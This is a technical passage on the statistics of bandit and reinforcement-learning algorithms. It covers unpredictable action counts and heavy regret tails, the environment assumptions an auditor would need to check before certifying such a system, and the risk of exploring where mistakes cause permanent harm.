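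If the share is uniform, one of the two actions gets less than a tenth of the rounds with probability about 0.2. In the long run, the system gives the higher rating to whichever action it has taken more often, so it explores whenever it takes the other one. The share of rounds in which it explores is therefore uniform between 0 and one half. One run may settle at 2% and another at 45%, and both have zero regret. UCB1 splits the rounds evenly and also has zero regret here, so the regret bound that the two methods share can't distinguish an even split from any of these outcomes.

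Kalvit and Zeevi call this behaviour incomplete learning, an older term for a more serious failure. As Qu and colleagues recount, Rothschild showed in 1974 that a policy that maximises discounted reward eventually settles on a single action, which may be the wrong one. Posterior sampling with two equally good actions loses no reward and keeps trying both, but it may never divide its rounds evenly between them.

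The proof for posterior sampling works only if rewards are always 0 or always 1. In the simulations, the distribution of shares flattens quickly as the common probability of a reward rises from 0. Kalvit and Zeevi note that simulations of other versions of posterior sampling show a similar spread even when mean rewards differ slightly, by up to order 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million rounds. The spread matters when a trial compares two vaccines of similar efficacy, or when a platform assigns tasks to equally capable workers, one of whom may get nearly all the work.

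### Which counts are predictable under posterior sampling

Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, settled the question for versions that draw from normal distributions. As T grows, the number of times an action is chosen becomes predictable if the action is inferior or the only best one. If several actions tie for best, their shares stay random however long the system runs, with a distribution that depends only on how many actions tie. The result holds for any reward noise with known, finite variance. There is still no full description for the version that uses Beta distributions with rewards of 0 or 1.

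Han also shows that a typical run can fall far below the Lai–Robbins floor, which applies only to the average over runs. With normal draws, a typical run takes an inferior action about as often as the floor for normally distributed rewards requires. But with draws from other suitable distributions, that count can grow arbitrarily slowly.

Shares stay random because of a feedback loop. Take two equally good actions whose rewards have variance 1, and let W_a be the error in the estimated average of action a, measured in standard errors. According to *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, which Yan and Zhong wrote, the chance that the system takes action 1 in the next round is

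$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_2}{t}}\,W_1-\sqrt{\frac{N_1}{t}}\,W_2\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. More data make the estimates more accurate, but W₁ and W₂ do not shrink, because the standard errors fall at the same rate as the errors. So chance errors in the rewards keep steering the system's choices.

Increasing the variance of the draws weakens the loop. If the expression in brackets equals 1, the system takes action 1 with probability 0.84. Multiplying the variance by ten divides the expression by √10 and lowers the probability to 0.62. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) proved in *Stable Thompson Sampling* that multiplying the variance by a factor that grows with T makes every count predictable, provided no more than two actions tie for best. Tied actions then get equal shares. The regret bound rises by at most the same factor, apart from constants.

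Their theorem requires the factor to grow faster than ln ln T but more slowly than √(ln T). Their simulations used 4(ln T)^0.4, which is about 9.7 for 10,000 rounds. This grows at a rate the theorem allows, but it is smaller than √(ln T) only when ln T exceeds a million. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* largely removes the upper restriction and allows any fixed number of ties. It also proves that adding a UCB-style bonus to each draw has the same stabilising effect.

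Stability can require much more exploration. In their simulations, Yan and Zhong widen posterior sampling by a variance factor of (1 + ln ln T)², which is about 13 for a million rounds. In the ten-action example, their large-T formula gives about 29,600 choices of each inferior action, compared with about 2,760 without the widening. All nine inferior actions would take up 27% of the rounds. In their own test, which had six actions with three tied for best, the widened version had only moderately more regret than ordinary posterior sampling over 5,000 runs. The gaps in that test were 0.2 or more, so inferior actions were easier to recognise than in the ten-action example.

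### Why the lowest regret makes counts unpredictable

A similar conflict arises for UCB algorithms. Let R be an algorithm's worst-case regret. Let S be the largest standard deviation, over all actions and all environments in the class, of the number of times the algorithm takes an action. A short calculation for two actions with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 shows how R limits S.

1. If the two actions are equally good, the system takes at least one of them, say action 2, T/2 times or more on average.
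2. Now lower the average reward of action 2 by 4R/T. Since the regret is at most R, the system can take action 2 at most R/(4R/T) = T/4 times on average.
3. The expected count has therefore fallen by at least T/4 over a change of 4R/T in the average reward, an average slope of at least T²/(16R).
4. The Cramér–Rao inequality limits how fast an expected value can respond to a parameter of the data. With at most T rewards to learn from, the slope can't exceed S√T.

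So R·S is at least T^{3/2}/16. If an algorithm has a worst-case regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, then in some environment it has a count with a standard deviation of at least 62,500. To keep its regret this low, the algorithm has to react to tiny differences between actions, so it reacts to noise when there is no difference.

Chen and Lu (2026) first established this trade-off, for large T, in *Bandit Allocational Instability*. The trade-off implies that if an algorithm's worst-case regret grows at the best possible rate, √T, then in some environment the standard deviation of its counts is of order T, the largest order possible. In *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026) proved that R·S is at least a constant times T^{3/2} whenever T is larger than A and R is at most one sixteenth of the largest possible regret. The constant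 does not depend on A or T.

Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) show in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* that MOSS, the UCB algorithm behind Bubeck and Liu's tighter bound, has unpredictable arm-pull counts, as do eight related algorithms that also have the best worst-case rate. Standard UCB's counts are predictable. A certificate that rewards the lowest worst-case regret would therefore favour algorithms whose exploration is hard to predict.

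Wang and colleagues also designed a UCB algorithm with a setting that trades higher regret for more predictable action counts, and they bound both the regret and the counts' standard deviation with explicit constants. For ten actions with rewards of 0 or 1 and a million rounds, the mildest setting guarantees that the number of times each action is taken has a standard deviation of at most about 15,900. This bound is informative, but the regret bound of about 7.3 million is not, since no algorithm can lose more than a million. The exploration is predictable because the algorithm's bonus is so large that, after a million rounds, it has barely begun to favour the best action, which it would take about 107,000 times, compared with about 99,000 times for each of the others.

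### Estimating rewards from the data

Unpredictable counts also distort estimates of the average rewards, and therefore of the gaps between them. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed average. It assumes that the number of observations doesn't depend on their values, but a bandit algorithm stops trying an action when its observed rewards are low.

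Under UCB1 this dependence fades as the counts become predictable. Han and colleagues prove that ordinary intervals are valid for large T, again for normally distributed rewards. Kalvit and Zeevi had earlier simulated one action that always gave a reward of 0.5 and another that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The standardised estimate of the gap was close to normally distributed under UCB1, but clearly not under posterior sampling.

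For posterior sampling with normal draws, an auditor can correct the interval instead of changing the algorithm. Han simulated the distribution of the standardised error for tied best actions. When two actions tie, its middle 95% runs from −2.57 to 1.90, so low estimates are more common than high ones. Interpolating between Han's figures, an ordinary 95% interval would miss the true average roughly one time in ten instead of one in twenty. A correct interval has to reach 2.57 standard errors above the observed average and 1.90 below it. (Han's printed formula has the two sides reversed, which would matter only for an asymmetric distribution such as this one.)

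The correction depends on how many actions tie for best, which an auditor doesn't know. But the simulated limits are similar for two to six tied actions, so an interval from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 2.57 above it would be safe for any number of ties up to six.

An auditor can use such intervals to estimate the gaps needed to calculate the ceiling and the floor. After a million rounds of UCB1 in the ten-action example, each inferior action has about 2,490 trials, enough to estimate its gap to within about 0.02. But by then the log already shows how many times each action was tried, which is the number the ceiling was supposed to bound, so the estimate is useful mainly for predicting later rounds.

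## How far can a single run depart from its expected regret?

The regret bounds so far limit the average regret over all possible runs. A single run has its own regret, R = Σ Δ_a N_a(T), where N_a(T) is now the actual count in that run. If one action is clearly the best, R is usually close to its average. For example, when two actions have normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and means 0.1 and 0, limit theorems cited by Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, give UCB and posterior sampling a typical regret of about 276 over a million rounds, with a standard deviation of about 105. But in rare runs the regret is hundreds of times higher, and such runs are most likely with the algorithms that have the lowest expected regret.

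### A tail that falls like 1/x

Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimized if, for large T, it takes each inferior action only as often as the Lai–Robbins floor requires, in every environment of a class. Posterior sampling is one example. Another is KL-UCB, a UCB algorithm whose index for an action is the highest average z for which N_a·KL(μ̂_a, z) is at most about ln t. For these algorithms and most continuous reward distributions, including the normal,

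$$P(R>x)\approx\frac{1}{x}$$

for every x between a fixed power of T (such as √T) and a fixed fraction of T. Markov's inequality already implies that the probability can't be much larger, because expected regret is logarithmic. The theorem adds that it isn't much smaller either.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the tail is a little lighter. If the best two actions average p and q, the probability for KL-UCB falls roughly like x to the power −ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q). This exponent is −1.32 for averages of 0.6 and 0.5, and it approaches −1 as p and q get closer. For posterior sampling, the theorem shows only that the tail is at least this heavy. The theorem assumes that no two actions have the same average, so it doesn't strictly cover the ten-action example.

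Here ≈ means only that ln P(R > x), divided by ln x, tends to −1. Both 100/x and 1/(100x) satisfy this, so the theorem gives the rate at which the probability declines but not its value.

### An unlucky start

Suppose KL-UCB chooses between two actions that succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and its first k trials of the better action all fail. After t rounds, the better action's index is 1 − t^(−1/k). The system returns to it only when this index exceeds that of the other action, which stays a little above 0.5. With k = 14, the index is still only 0.48 after 10,000 rounds, so the system spends almost the whole run on the worse action. The probability of 14 straight failures is 0.4¹⁴, or about 3 in a million. In general, after about ln x/ln 2 initial failures, the system does not try the better action again for x rounds. That many failures occur with probability x^(−1.32), which has the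 same exponent as the theorem.

The opposite mistake, overrating the inferior action, is far less likely to last. The system keeps taking an action it overrates, so the error persists only if the lucky rewards continue for a number of rounds proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially in T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the estimates for the inferior actions are almost always accurate. The log of a failed run therefore looks unremarkable, with thousands of trials and a correct average for one action and a few poor results for another.

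The proof uses a change of measure, which compares two environments as the argument for the Lai–Robbins floor did. Lower the best action's average from μ⋆ to some value z below the second-best average μ₂. In this altered environment, an optimized algorithm takes the action only about ln T/KL(z, μ₂) times and spends nearly all its rounds on the second action. The same data can occur in the real environment, but each trial of the best action makes them less likely by a factor of about e^(−KL(z, μ⋆)). So the real system spends nearly all its rounds on the second action with a probability of at least roughly

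$$T^{-\mathrm{KL}(z,\mu^{\star})/\mathrm{KL}(z,\mu_2)}.$$

This holds for every z below μ₂, and the smallest ratio gives the strongest bound. For normal rewards with averages of 0.1 and 0, the ratio is 1.21 at z = −1 and 1.02 at z = −10, and it tends to 1 as z falls further. For rewards of 0 or 1 with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.32 at z = 0, the lowest possible value of z. An algorithm that quickly stops choosing actions with low observed rewards has low expected regret, but this also means a few unlucky rewards are enough to make it stop choosing the best action.

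### Running many copies

An operator who runs many copies of a system will eventually see these failures. Suppose each copy runs for 10,000 rounds and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing most of the run. A trial with 500 copies would have about a 5% chance of including a failure, while a deployment of 100,000 copies would include about ten. If the runs were ten times as long, failures would be ten times rarer but each would add ten times as much regret, so the average regret from failures would stay the same. The theorem gives only a rate, so the true number of failures could also be one or a hundred.

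The failures also dominate the variance. When the tail falls like 1/x, the average of R^p for any p above 1 grows almost as fast as T^(p−1) or faster. Taking p = 2, the standard deviation of regret grows almost as fast as √T or faster, while the spread among typical runs grows only like √(ln T). A few hundred test runs would probably be too few for the estimated standard deviation to show this difference.

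### Rewards that are noisier than the design assumes

An algorithm optimized for normal rewards has a regret tail of about 1/x, the heaviest that still allows logarithmic expected regret, so its expected regret is no longer logarithmic if the tail gets any heavier. If the best action's rewards vary more than assumed, an unlucky start becomes more likely. With an assumed variance of σ² and a true variance of σ₀², Fan and Glynn find a tail exponent of −σ²/σ₀² for both KL-UCB and posterior sampling with normal priors. Correlation between an action's successive rewards has a similar effect, even if the assumed variance is right, because one bad reward makes another more likely. For a correlation of β, KL-UCB's exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β), and simulations suggest this is exact.

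| Normal rewards, KL-UCB | Tail exponent | Expected regret grows at least roughly like |
|---|---|---|
| As the design assumes | −1 | ln T |
| Variance 1.5 times the assumed value | −0.67 | T^0.33 |
| Variance 4 times the assumed value | −0.25 | T^0.75 |
| Correlation of 0.15 | −0.74 | T^0.26 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | −0.33 | T^0.67 |

With a large enough variance or correlation, the power gets as close to 1 as one likes, and regret becomes almost proportional to the number of rounds.

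Independent rewards of 0 or 1 give an exponent below −1, but correlation can raise it to −1 or higher. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best action succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best 70%. With independent rewards, the exponent is −1.34. If the best action instead succeeds with probability 0.825 after a success and 0.7 after a failure, its average is still 80%, but the exponent is −1.00. With probabilities of 0.875 and 0.5, the exponent is −0.58, and expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as T^0.42.

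### What a lighter tail costs

UCB1 has a much lighter tail than the optimized algorithms. Its bonus is the one KL-UCB would use for normal rewards of variance 1, but rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. For arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula for mismatched designs gives UCB1 a tail exponent of about −6.9. In return, its expected regret for large T is about four times the minimum.

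Fan and Glynn's repair makes this trade-off adjustable. Replacing ln t in KL-UCB's index with (1 + b) ln t makes the system explore 1 + b times as much, which raises expected regret by the same factor and lowers the tail exponent to −(1 + b) or below. With b = 1, expected regret doubles, while the chance of losing most of a 10,000-round run falls from roughly 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 100 million. Expected regret also stays logarithmic for normal rewards with up to 1 + b times the assumed variance. Any algorithm with a tail exponent of −(1 + b) or lower in every environment must explore at least 1 + b times as much as the Lai–Robbins floor requires. The extra exploration seems small when that floor is 0.6% of rounds, as it is in the ten-action example over a million rounds.

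Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that if an algorithm's regret is logarithmic in each fixed environment, its probability of large regret cannot fall faster than every power of T. This applies to standard UCB algorithms and to posterior sampling with Beta or normal priors. Their alternative uses a bonus that starts much larger and then shrinks like 1/N_a instead of 1/√N_a, until an action has had about T/A trials. Its worst-case regret is still of order √(AT ln T), and the probability of a regret above x falls roughly like e^(−x/√(AT)).

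This bound has explicit constants. For ten actions with rewards of 0 or 1 and a million rounds, with the tuning constants set to 4, it limits expected regret to about 94,100 in every environment. The probability that regret reaches 200,000 is at most about 2 in 10¹⁴. This probability bound is uninformative in the ten-action example, because with gaps of 0.1 no run can have regret above 100,000. Setting the indices equal, as in the earlier prediction for UCB1, suggests that the algorithm also explores much more, choosing each inferior action about 11,300 times, compared with 2,490 for UCB1.

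*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the intermediate tradeoffs between expected regret and tail risk. If expected regret in each fixed environment may grow like T^β, the probability of a large regret can fall no faster than e^(−T^β), apart from logarithmic factors, and an algorithm can achieve this rate only if it is given T in advance. Otherwise, the best possible rate for the probability that regret exceeds x is e^(−x^β), which is weaker for every x below T, so a system deployed without an end date must have a heavier tail.

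### Other rewards and changing situations

Fan and Glynn's exact exponents cover families of reward distributions with one unknown parameter, such as normal distributions with a known variance. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the theory to a version of KL-UCB that needs to know much less about the rewards, for example only that they lie in a fixed range. It proves that the exponent is at most −1 for the second-best action and at most −2 for the third-best, which can dominate a run only if both better actions give poor rewards early on.

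Markov's inequality already gave the exponent of −1 for regrets above a fixed power of T, so the new upper bound is mainly informative for smaller regrets and lower-ranked actions. The lower bound on the tail also extends to general distributions, but it can be trivial, for instance when the best action always gives a reward of exactly 1 and so can't have an unlucky start. The two bounds match when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, and for rewards of 0 or 1 they confirm the earlier exponent. A gap remains for other bounded rewards, and Panda and Agrawal leave posterior sampling to future work. An operator who doesn't know the shape of the reward distribution now has a proven rate of decline for this algorithm's tail, but still can't derive a probability to state in a certificate.

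*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) gives the first tail bounds on regret for episodic MDPs, where actions change the situation. It studies a variant of UCBVI whose bonus grows with n^α, a power of the number of episodes n, instead of log n. The bound on the probability of a large regret eventually falls to about e^(−n^α), but the bound on expected regret also grows like n^α. The constants are explicit but large. For the earlier system with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, if every suboptimal action lowers the expected return by at least 0.1, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 89 million episodes, even without the term that grows with n.

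### What follows from expected regret alone

If we know only a bound on expected regret, we can bound the regret of a single run only with Markov's inequality, as we did for a single environment. For ten actions and a million rounds, the information-ratio bound on expected regret is 3,390. Markov's inequality then shows only that a run's regret reaches 3.39 million with probability at most 0.001, which is uninformative because no run can lose that much.

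No stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions. A system that loses 2,240 in every run has the same expected regret as one that loses 100,000 in 2.24% of runs and nothing in the others. An operator with very many independent copies may care only about the average, in which case a bound on expected regret is enough. Certifying a single copy, or certifying with a small error probability δ, requires a different theorem.

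The standard guarantee for a single run is a high-probability bound. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe the usual version, in which the designer chooses δ in advance and builds it into the bonus. Regret is then at most of order √(AT ln(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds only for the chosen δ, and it does not limit regret in the runs where the bound fails.

None of these regret bounds ensures that a particular run explores enough. In the run with fourteen early failures, the system takes the better action 14 times in 10,000 rounds and otherwise follows its own ratings. It would easily pass a certificate that allows at most 500 departures from the highest-rated action, even though its regret is large because it explores too little.

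## Which assumptions about the environment would have to be checked?

The error probability in a regret bound is valid only if the environment meets the assumptions of the proof. Anyone certifying a system with such a bound would have to check seven of these assumptions. Logs can reveal some violations, but they contain no evidence about actions the system has never tried or states it has never visited. This gap matters most for the assumption that the system can recover from its mistakes.

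| Assumption | What the proof uses it for | What a log cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded or light-tailed rewards | Valid confidence intervals, and a limit on the cost when one fails | An extreme reward too rare to have occurred yet |
| Unchanging environment | Treating old rewards as evidence about current averages | A change after the log ends |
| Fresh noise in every round | Intervals that shrink like 1/√N_a | Correlated rewards from a rarely tried action |
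| Correct model class | Keeping the true reward function in the confidence set | A different shape where there are no data |
| Markov property with a known state | Treating all visits to a state as alike | A hidden cause with weak effects |
| Correctly recorded rewards | Equating the recorded reward with what the operator wants | An error in every record of an action |
| Resets or recoverable mistakes | Limiting the loss from a single bad action | Permanent harm from an untried action |

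### Rewards, noise and recording

Russo and Van Roy's proof for A actions assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and they note that it extends to light-tailed rewards, whose extreme values are very improbable. Clicks and other yes-or-no outcomes meet this assumption, but money and physical damage may not. If an action causes a loss of 1,000,000 once in 100,000 trials and otherwise gives a reward between 0 and 1, the rare loss lowers its average reward by about 10, yet there is about a 90% chance that the loss never occurs in 10,000 trials. An operator can make the assumption true by capping recorded rewards and losses at a fixed limit, but then the regret bound does not cover losses beyond that limit.

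Fresh noise means that a reward's deviation from its average has a mean of zero whatever happened before. Even mild correlation between successive rewards makes very large regret more likely, as the tail results showed. An auditor can estimate this correlation from the log, but needs about 350 pairs of successive rewards from an action to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. In the run where the system abandons the best action after fourteen failures, that action has only thirteen pairs, all identical. The check works best for actions that the system takes often, so it helps least with the most lasting mistakes, which concern actions that the system has stopped taking.

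Some recording errors can't be detected from the log alone. Suppose faulty software records a fifth of action 1's successes as failures in the ten-action example. The action's recorded average falls from 0.6 to 0.48, below the 0.5 of the other nine. A system with low regret on the recorded rewards will then avoid the best action and lose 0.1 in expected reward in nearly every round. Because the log looks the same as it would if action 1 really averaged 0.48, an auditor needs a second source, such as receipts or patient records, to find the error. If that source supplies 21 successes of action 1, there is a 99% chance that the log records at least one of them as a failure.

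### An unchanging environment and a complete state

A change in the environment can cause large regret because old data outweigh new data. Suppose that after a million rounds of UCB1 in the ten-action example, the average reward of action 1 drops from 0.6 to 0.4. UCB1 has taken this action about 978,000 times, so its recorded average falls slowly. By the calculation used earlier to predict UCB1's counts, UCB1 takes action 1, now the worst, about 400,000 times in the next 500,000 rounds. The regret from these choices is about 40,000, compared with a predicted 2,240 for the first million rounds.

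Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test for changes in the environment over time. It uses the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected future reward of each action in each state if the system acts optimally afterwards.

1. For each possible change point, estimate the optimal Q-function separately from the data before and after it.
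2. Measure the difference between the two estimates, with less weight on change points near the ends of the log, and take the largest value.
3. Simulate how large this value would be by chance in an unchanging environment. If the observed value is among the largest 5%, report a change.

In simulations with 25 or 100 logged trajectories of 100 time steps, the test kept false alarms near the chosen 5%. It detected more changes with more trajectories, and detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones. Li and colleagues also applied it to a study in which an app sends medical interns messages that encourage physical activity. Interns can get used to the messages or feel overburdened by them, so a message that helps at first may later do harm. For some medical specialties, accounting for changes produced a policy with an estimated gain of 100 walking steps per person per day.

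The test excludes change points in the first and last parts of the log (the first and last tenth in the simulations) because they would leave too little data on one side. It can therefore miss a recent change, which is the kind an overseer most needs to know about. No test of past data can show that the environment will stay the same during the period a certificate covers.

The Markov property can fail even if the environment's dynamics stay fixed. Suppose a controller's state includes a machine's temperature but not its wear. Visits to the same temperature then mix new and worn machines, and the average over those visits may describe neither. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) tests for this with two prediction models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards to the previous state and action.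 If the current state and action contain everything relevant, the two models' errors are uncorrelated. The test checks for correlation across many random transformations of the data and several time lags.

Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of hourly data on blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. They tested states that covered the last one, two, three and four hours, and obtained p-values of 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. With a cut-off of 0.01, they concluded that four hours were enough. Of the ten lengths they compared, four hours also gave the policy with the highest estimated value. However, 0.068 is weak support, since a cut-off of 0.1 would have rejected four hours as well.

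In another simulation, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears the correct side 70% of the time. The tiger's position is hidden, so no number of past observations makes the state complete. With a cut-off of 0.1, the test detected the violation in well over half of the runs in almost all settings, but missed it in the remaining runs.

Adding past observations to the state can restore the Markov property, but it greatly increases the number of states. In the earlier system with 20 states and 5 actions, the last four states and the three actions between them have 20 million possible combinations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term of Goo and Hong's bound for PSRL then becomes informative after a billion episodes instead of 1,000.

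The theory behind both tests assumes that each logged action depended only on the state at that time. UCB algorithms and posterior sampling violate this assumption because they choose actions using all earlier rewards, so the tests' guarantees don't cover logs from the systems that the regret bounds describe. Including the algorithm's counts and averages in the state would formally meet the assumption, but the counts always grow, so the system would never visit the same state twice. Data from a randomised trial meet the assumption, but a randomised trial is itself a form of exploration.

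### Linear and smooth models

Regret bounds for problems with related actions assume that the true reward function belongs to a known class, such as the linear functions of given features. If the function is outside that class, the confidence set may exclude it no matter how much data the system collects.

For linear models of MDPs, Steier recommends checking Bellman residuals, which measure how far the estimated value of a state and action is from the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The practitioner collects data with random actions, fits the value functions to part of the data, and computes the residuals on the rest. If the residuals grow with the number of steps, the linear class is wrong. Small residuals are weaker evidence that the class is right, because they cover only states that random actions reach. Many guarantees for richer models also need Bellman completeness,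 which means that one step of backward planning never leads outside the class. Steier says this can rarely be checked in practice.

For smooth functions, research on safe Bayesian optimisation has examined the problem most closely. Bayesian optimisation searches for the input at which an unknown function is highest. Its safe version, SafeOpt, must also avoid every input whose value is below a safety threshold. Engineers have used it to tune controllers and brain stimulation. It tries an input only if a lower confidence bound there is above the threshold. The bounds come from a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a mean μ_t(x) and a standard deviation σ_t(x) for each input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function f satisfies

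$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x),\qquad \beta_t=\lVert f\rVert_k+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

for all inputs and times. Here R limits the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and K_t contains the similarities between the inputs tried so far. The remaining quantity, ‖f‖_k, is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that belongs to the model. Roughly, it is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

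Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, such as β = 2. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function with a norm of 10:

| How β was set | Runs that tried an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5, δ = 0.01 | 1,338 |
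| Formula with the true norm, δ = 0.01 | 0 |

With δ = 0.01, a valid bound would allow about 100 failures. Using a norm four times too small led to 13 times as many.

Observations give only a lower limit on the norm, because a function can fit all of them and still have a narrow spike between two. Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive an upper limit from realistic engineering knowledge either. Choosing a very large value doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how large is large enough, and the bounds may become so wide that the algorithm can't try anything new.

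Their alternative, LoSBO, uses a limit L on how steeply the function can change and a limit E on the noise. Once the system has observed a value y at one input, another input at distance d is safe if y − E − Ld is at least the threshold. For example, with an observed value of 5, a threshold of 0, noise of at most 1 and a slope of at most 2, every input within a distance of 2 is safe. If both limits are right, the guarantee holds with certainty. Engineers are more likely to know a slope limit than a norm, but estimating the slope limit from data has the same flaw, because the trials needed for the estimate already have to be safe.

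Later papers disagree about whether the norm can be estimated. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data, but still assumes that the function belongs to the model's space. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that SafeOpt's safety can't currently be ensured in practice while it relies on a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) then proved a safety theorem for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data. Since any finite set of observations also fits functions with much larger norms, such an estimate still requires some assumption about the untried inputs.

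### Testing requires exploration

The slope limit is one case of a general circularity. Take two environments that differ only in the average reward of one action. Until the system takes that action, both environments produce any given log with the same probability, so no test can tell them apart. If the probability that the system ever takes the action is at most q, a test with a false-alarm rate of α detects the difference with probability at most α + q. In the earlier example with a badly wrong prior, posterior sampling had at most a 0.0001 probability of trying the risky action in 10,000 rounds. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore detect that this action is better than assumed with probability at most 5.01%.

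A certificate that limits exploration makes its own assumptions harder to check. The sample certificate for the ten-action system allows 500 departures from the highest-rated action in 10,000 rounds. Split evenly, that gives each of the other nine actions about 55 trials, enough to estimate its average reward only to within about 0.13, which is larger than the example's gaps of 0.1. With 1,000 actions, the same 500 departures would give each of the others about half a trial on average.

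Structural knowledge can provide information about actions the system hasn't tried. In a linear model with ten features, trials of a few dozen well-chosen actions provide information about all the others, and a limit on how fast the reward changes between similar actions extends each observation to its neighbours. Such knowledge can come from physics, engineering limits or the way the reward is defined, and an overseer can assess these reasons without any exploration. But an untried action may not fit the linear model, and the error probability δ doesn't include that chance.

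A simulator is another option, because a system can try everything there without doing harm, but it is difficult to show that the simulator is accurate. The PSRL analysis showed that a model's errors matter only along the path that the policy takes in reality, so comparing the simulator with reality under the current policy checks only that policy's path. A driving simulator might match years of ordinary traffic and still be wrong about what happens after a manoeuvre that no driver has attempted.

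An operator can also explore before deployment, under supervision. Steier describes reward-free exploration, which collects data that cover the whole MDP well enough to plan for any later reward. In a finite MDP with S states, this needs about S times as much data as learning for a single reward. Steier also recommends measuring how well existing data cover the states that a new policy would visit, and not deploying the policy if coverage is poor. If the data miss some of those states entirely, no method can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions. A supervised pilot makes the assumptions testable by exploring earlier, so an accurate certificate would have to count the pilot's exploration too.

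### Why regret bounds presuppose recovery

All of these ways of gathering evidence fail if a single trial can do permanent damage. Bandit problems and episodic MDPs rule out such damage by definition, and regret bounds for settings without resets typically assume that the system can recover from any state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes in some form that no single mistake does too much harm.

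Without such an assumption, low regret is impossible in general. Suppose a system must open one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the system can't tell which is which. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T if the left door is the good one and pT if the right door is. For any p, at least one of these is T/2 or more.

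A low average loss can also hide a high risk of permanent failure. If each round has a 0.1% chance of permanent failure, the loss looks like 0.001 per round, but the system has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

The exploration that low regret requires is dangerous in such an environment. In the ten-action example, the Lai–Robbins floor is about 677 trials of each inferior action in a million rounds. If each trial of one of these actions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing permanent harm, 677 trials would have a 49% chance of causing it.

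### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. This is a weaker demand than low regret, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as possible inside the trap. Their proof shows that such an agent must try everything:

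1. Choose any plan of limited length that a program could carry out, and any situation that keeps recurring.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has carried out the plan n times in that situation. After that, it gives the highest possible reward forever.
3. If the agent stops after n − 1 attempts, the two environments look the same to it, but in the imagined one it misses the highest reward forever.
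4. The agent's guarantee covers the imagined environment too, so it has to make another attempt. This holds for every n.

The argument assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly the highest reward forever. If some plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε on each attempt, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to reach the situations in which it could be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They also prove a slightly weaker version of the result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, including a form of posterior sampling for general environments.

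The theorem depends on how many environments the agent has to consider possible. If a designer can rule out the imagined environments in advance, for example because rewards are known to be linear, step 4 no longer applies. The theorem also gives no time by which the harm will occur, so it can't show that a system will be destroyed during a limited deployment. It does show that requiring eventual optimality in every environment is dangerous for a system that can suffer permanent harm.

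An agent can avoid this fate if it stops exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The prior probability that the risky action never starts giving 1 is one half, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the risky action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to 1/103. Trying again is then worth at most 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward stops exploring. It is then no longer guaranteed to become optimal eventually, and it may never find a better action.

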